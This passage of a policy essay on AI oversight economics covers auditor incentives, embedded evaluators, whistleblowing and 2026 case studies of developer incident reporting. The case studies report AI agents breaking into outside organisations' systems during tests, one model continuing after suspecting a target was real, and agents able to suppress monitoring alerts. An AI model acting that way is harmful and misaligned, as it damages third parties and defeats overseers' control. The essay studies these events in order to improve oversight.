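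The experiment made most of these changes together, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or checking mattered most. Checking is also easier for a factory, where a second engineer can measure the same chimney, than for a safety case, on which two competent reviewers may honestly disagree. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on a company for work can have a very low d, and that d can rise without new auditors. Under the Illinois law, developers will hire their own auditors from 2028, as factories in Gujarat did before the change.

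Readers also learn little from an audit unless they know how deep it went. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The paper recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

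The levels are a rough guide to d. A regulator could decide, for example, that an AAL-1 audit never replaces one of its own reviews but an AAL-2 audit sometimes does. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, because a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days.

To prevent capture, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They treat new ways of paying auditors as urgent but unsettled. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how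 much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt the controls they propose for auditors.

### Paying reviewers for what they find

Paying reviewers for each violation they catch can fail to make them diligent. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show how in *Both Eyes Open*, which models a market where governments license private reviewers and AI companies have to use one. A reviewer first decides whether to invest in good staff and tools, and companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. In the cases of most interest, companies behave safely under a careful reviewer, who then has no violations to catch, and recklessly under a careless one, who detects nothing.

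The table puts the payoffs into dollars, on the assumption that being careful costs a reviewer $10 million.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Behave safely | Take the risk |
| $12 million bounty for catching violations | Loses $10 million | 0 |
| $12 million fee, which the reviewer loses if it misses a violation | Gains $2 million | 0 |

A careful reviewer never earns the bounty, because the companies it reviews commit no violations. Reviewers then stop investing in care, and companies go back to taking risks. The second payment rule, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", rewards the reviewer for deterring violations as well as for finding them. If a careless reviewer never detects an unsafe company, the fee must exceed the extra cost of being careful. If it detects each unsafe company with probability p, the fee must exceed that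 cost divided by 1 − p², because a reviewer with two unsafe companies keeps the fee only by catching both. With p at 0.3, the minimum rises from $10 million to about $11 million.

Bounties may still work for a while if violations are common, but they give reviewers a reason to see flaws that aren't there, which raises e, the rate of false accusations. A vigilant fee works only if somebody eventually discovers what the reviewer missed. If the government discovers only a quarter of missed violations, a careless reviewer who misses one keeps the fee three times in four, and by the same logic the fee must exceed $40 million. Bova and colleagues accept that the government still needs its own capacity to monitor companies, and warn that overgenerous fees lead to too much regulation where risks are low.

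The rule raises d by making skilled reviewers profitable. A developer could still capture a reviewer by promising other work worth more than the fee, so the rule works best together with the random assignment used in Gujarat.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit outside evaluators. Apollo Research's report on OpenAI will probably not appear before March 2027, so it is too early to judge what such evaluators find.

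Their access should raise d more than anything else discussed here, because they can question engineers and look for results that the developer left out of its documents. They also raise a for the claims they examine. The effect on F depends on whether their findings are published, because a published finding may reach regulators, customers and courts, while one that stays inside OpenAI does the company little harm. OpenAI's right to ask for redactions could therefore weaken the effect on F.

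The arrangement is weak compared with the Gujarat reforms. OpenAI agreed to these evaluators itself, and no law requires it to invite them back. An organisation that wants another four months inside OpenAI may soften its criticism without being asked to. Evaluators who share an office with engineers may also come to like them, or apply for jobs at the company. A regulator could reduce these risks by assigning organisations to developers, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. The contracts should also run for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short after a bad finding.

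Embedded evaluators can also mislead the regulator if it reviews the company less because they are there. Apollo's team, for example, is assessing only covert behaviour, so a clean result from it would not show whether the same models could help to make a biological weapon.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a flaw before any reviewer does, and they can tell the regulator which filing to open and where to look. Suppose employees report three in ten serious flaws and reviewers confirm 80 per cent of those reports. The other flaws face the usual 10 per cent chance of detection. The overall chance is

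0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 per cent

and a loss of about $161 million is enough to deter the developer, instead of $500 million. Bad tips do less damage than one might expect. If they used up half of the regulator's reviews, the chance of detection would fall only to 27.5 per cent.

A good channel therefore raises both a and d for the filings that need it most, and it also covers internal deployments that never produce a filing. Developers can weaken it by telling fewer employees about test results, threatening their unvested shares, or sending complaints to the manager who approved the release. Because California's law protects only staff who handle safety risks, it may not cover an engineer who comes across a hidden result, and probably doesn't cover outside evaluators.

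Protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a damaged career, so some laws also pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. Thirty per cent of California's $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher at a frontier developer earns in a year. The same share of a $1.2 billion EU fine would be $360 million, enough to attract invented accusations as well as true ones, so a government copying the scheme would need to cap the reward.

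## Checking the predictions against what developers did

Rewards for whistleblowers, like fines and audits, improve safety only if developers respond to gains and losses roughly as the models assume. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 allows a first check. If the models are right, it should show four patterns:

- Developers report incidents late or in little detail when nobody is likely to check.
- They take risks in activities that no duty covers.
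- They disclose a problem once they expect others to expose it.
- They rarely accept a costly delay unless someone compels them.

Confusion, overwork or honest disagreement could produce the same patterns, so each episode should be checked against the company's own account and other explanations.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, the first it had launched at that level. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the classification a precaution and added automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions.

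Within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued a High rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, which OpenAI did not appear to have. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts had found no such ability, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

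But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure autonomy. OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the system card on the day of release instead of amending the framework first. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

This fits the models if OpenAI chose the reading of an unclear rule that let it release on time. But OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along and drafted the rule badly. It also rated the AI model High without proof and published its interpretation where critics could find it. If it had rated the AI model lower, it might have avoided the complaint.

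The Midas Project and Encode, which both criticised the release, were also in a dispute with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes subpoenas that OpenAI had sent to both groups. The groups saw them as intimidation over SB 53, while OpenAI said they concerned its litigation with Elon Musk.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The advocacy group ARI had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic verification. Here, outsiders found grounds for suspicion in a public document within days, but settling the dispute would have required access to the model and the test results.

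The argument resumed in July, after more capable OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it too. Several experts also thought the July models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, OpenAI did not say whether they had reached that level and promised a technical report. Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. A developer that defines its own threshold vaguely can keep working while people argue about whether its models have crossed it.

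### When each company knew and whom it told

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into outside organisations' systems during tests by several companies. The table shows when OpenAI and Google learned of some of these incidents and when others learned of them.

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Google, three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | July | 18 June | May |
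| Company knew | By 21 July | By 12 August | End of July |
| Those affected knew | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September | Google contacted them, on a date it has not given |
| Public knew | Hugging Face announced it in mid-July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Late September, from Australia's prime minister | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

The Medicare case has the fullest record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after the company began reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company told the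 agency responsible on 10 September.

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* start from the agent's first access in June. OpenAI documented the incident about 55 days later, then took another 29 days to email the agency. The first period is evidence of poor monitoring, while the second is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI reported what it knew. Those 29 days are nearly twice the 15 days California allows for a reportable incident.

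OpenAI wrote to an address that takes security tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The message was reasonably informative. OpenAI described what the agent had done, reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing.

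The company says it waited for fuller information. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that it is better to inform "even with partial information". On 16 September OpenAI had published a new reporting framework with six cases of misbehaviour by its models, which did not include the Medicare incident. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Although security is a good reason to delay publishing a weakness in somebody's system, it does not justify a delay in warning the owner.

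On 6 November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions because it found their incident reports incomplete. Its commissioner Henna Virkkunen spoke to journalists in Lisbon a few days later. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes her as saying that the Commission still lacked a full picture and was asking, among other things, which models had caused the incidents.

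Virkkunen also offered an innocent explanation, that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI gave another in September, when it said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour in training and testing, according to SiliconANGLE. Both explanations are plausible, but developers facing stricter checks would have had more reason to monitor their agents and agree on a standard. The reports were late or incomplete, as the models predict, but it is unclear how much of that came from weak checks.

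### Risks in testing that the laws barely covered

These incidents happened in tests, where the new AI laws are weakest. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack on Hugging Face triggered no duty under SB 53. There is doubt about whether the EU's AI Act covers tests. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

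OpenAI took fewer precautions in this setting than it would with a public product. It had intentionally reduced its models' safeguards for the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, as KPBS reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The reduced safeguards have an innocent explanation, because safeguards can stop a model from showing the worst it can do, which is what the test was meant to measure. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse, because monitoring would not have interfered with the test.

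The incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta look more like accidents. All three involved tests run by Irregular, an outside security company, which blamed the same problem for all of them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. New models also spend their first weeks in tests, so some incidents would happen during testing whatever the law covered.

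These cases contain no evidence that developers moved work out of public view to escape a disclosure duty. To find out whether they did, a regulator would have to compare how much developers used models internally before and after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI's response is also evidence against a wish to keep testing unregulated. On 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. The legislative session was almost over, and the head of Hugging Face had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. Even so, the duty OpenAI requested would have covered its own incident.

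### Disclosure before and after exposure

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within about a week of Hugging Face announcing the intrusion. By then, an investigation might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, so the quick disclosure fits the prediction that companies disclose once they expect exposure. But this was also the most serious incident, and a conscientious company would have hurried too. OpenAI also went beyond what an exposed company needed to do by bringing in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

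Google's case makes it a little easier to separate the effect of exposure from that of seriousness. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and Meta disclosed a similar incident at around the same time. Google confirmed its three intrusions on 18 September, about seven weeks after it learned of them. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

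Google argued that the intrusions had done no harm and did not need to be made public. It said its model had stopped each time it realised that a system was real, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting this. Google also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied that the real problem was models going beyond their limits and carrying out actual cyberattacks. Google's argument may be right, but outsiders could not assess it until the intrusions became public.

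This comparison supports the exposure prediction for Google but weakens it as a general rule. The companies had the same contractor and heard at about the same time, so each faced a similar chance that the story would come out. Anthropic and Meta still published within days. Differences in company policy, or in how the models behaved, explain this better than the chance of exposure.

Other disclosures are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare incident before it became public, and in September it published six previously undisclosed cases. But 15 American states had already demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth incident after one of its researchers resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms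 Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This sequence fits the prediction but doesn't show that the resignation prompted the report.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

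If California proves its account, the case will be the clearest example so far of thin reporting. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, which means many may have been minor.

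The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state has reason to make the answers sound poor because it is suing, though a company that expects a lawsuit also has legal reasons to say little. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the state. It also objects to being singled out for a problem that it says every major developer has found.

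The penalties show how much F can depend on laws that don't mention AI. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than one maximum fine under SB 53. But the state is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Taking back profits deters little by itself when detection is unlikely. In the running example, a developer with a one-in-ten chance of losing its $50 million gain loses only $5 million on average.

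The lawsuit may also discourage honesty, because it draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer could conclude that it is safer not to look for such behaviour, or not to publish what it finds. California could reduce this effect by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and in full.

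### Pauses, a cancelled release and a withdrawn pledge

The strongest evidence against the models is that developers accepted several delays that no regulator had ordered, including OpenAI's two-week training pause in August. At the invented figure of $5.5 million a day, delaying a release by two weeks would cost $77 million, more than the $50 million gain that tempts the developer in the running example. OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

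Anthropic made similar choices. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

A company that cared only about money might have done the same after July. Another break-in could have driven away customers and brought more lawsuits, so OpenAI's expected loss from carrying on had risen. thezvi's best guess is that OpenAI's training was producing too much visible misbehaviour for the company to keep pretending not to notice. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, suggests that a pause lets OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down.

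According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen raised a similar suspicion in October, saying that companies' warnings about their own technology could be part of their marketing. She also saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead some companies to sell products they had not tested enough. Neither she nor Dixit offers evidence about motives, and two weeks of idle research would be expensive, which counts against marketing as the motive.

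Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint, because the model would have served paying customers badly. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April is a better counterexample. The company gave up sales to learn about the risks, months before any of the break-ins became public.

By contrast, changes to the companies' written policies match the earlier calculation, in which a rival's likely release raises the gain from going ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over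 a competitor. Both changes may also be sincere attempts to reduce risk, since a careful developer that stops alone could leave the lead to a careless one.

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping the pledge. A company can be willing to stop for a few weeks after something has gone wrong and still refuse to promise an open-ended halt. In these cases, developers accepted delays of weeks, mostly after a visible failure. None stopped for months over a danger that had not yet appeared, which is the situation where the models predict the greatest need for compulsion.

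### How much these cases can prove

A pattern that fits the models well is weak evidence for them if another explanation fits it almost as well. Suppose the models imply an 80 per cent chance that a company reports an incident late, and ordinary disorganisation implies 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should give the models a 57 per cent probability after one late report, and 76 per cent after four independent ones. But the cases of 2026 aren't independent, because OpenAI accounts for most of them and a single contractor ran the tests at Google, Anthropic and Meta.

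The known cases are also a biased sample, because incidents that companies successfully hid left no record. The cases come from a period when checks were weak nearly everywhere, so they can't show how the same companies would behave under strict checks. They can't provide values for a, d or F either, but they do rule out the extreme claims that developers never voluntarily accept a costly delay and that voluntary disclosure gives regulators all the information they need.

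A regulator could learn much more by collecting the same facts about every incident and every delayed release.

| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| When an incident happened, when an employee noticed it, and when the company told the victim, the regulator and the public | Whether delays come from poor monitoring or reluctance to report |
| Who found it, and whether anyone outside already knew | Whether companies disclose mainly when they expect exposure |
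| Whether a legal duty covered it | Whether duties make reports faster or fuller |
| The number of test runs and the amount of internal use | Whether incidents are more common or companies are just finding more of them |
| Planned and actual release dates, with the reason for any change | How much delay developers accept, and for which risks |
| Changes to safety frameworks, and the next release each one affected | Whether developers loosen their rules to fit a model |

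The most useful comparison would be between incidents that a company must report by law and similar ones that it needn't. If only the reportable incidents reach the regulator quickly, the legal duty is probably the reason, but if both kinds do, the company's own policy is a better explanation. The regulator would also need a way to learn of the incidents that needn't be reported, such as a confidential log that it inspects once a year.

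Testing whether a legal duty makes companies report incidents on time takes more incidents than the public record contains. If companies reported 70 per cent of incidents on time under a duty and 40 per cent without one, a regulator would need about 42 incidents of each kind, or 84 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. OpenAI's losses of control, at 80 or so, come close to that total. If California obtains the dates for each, it will have better evidence on reporting delays than any now public, though only for one company.
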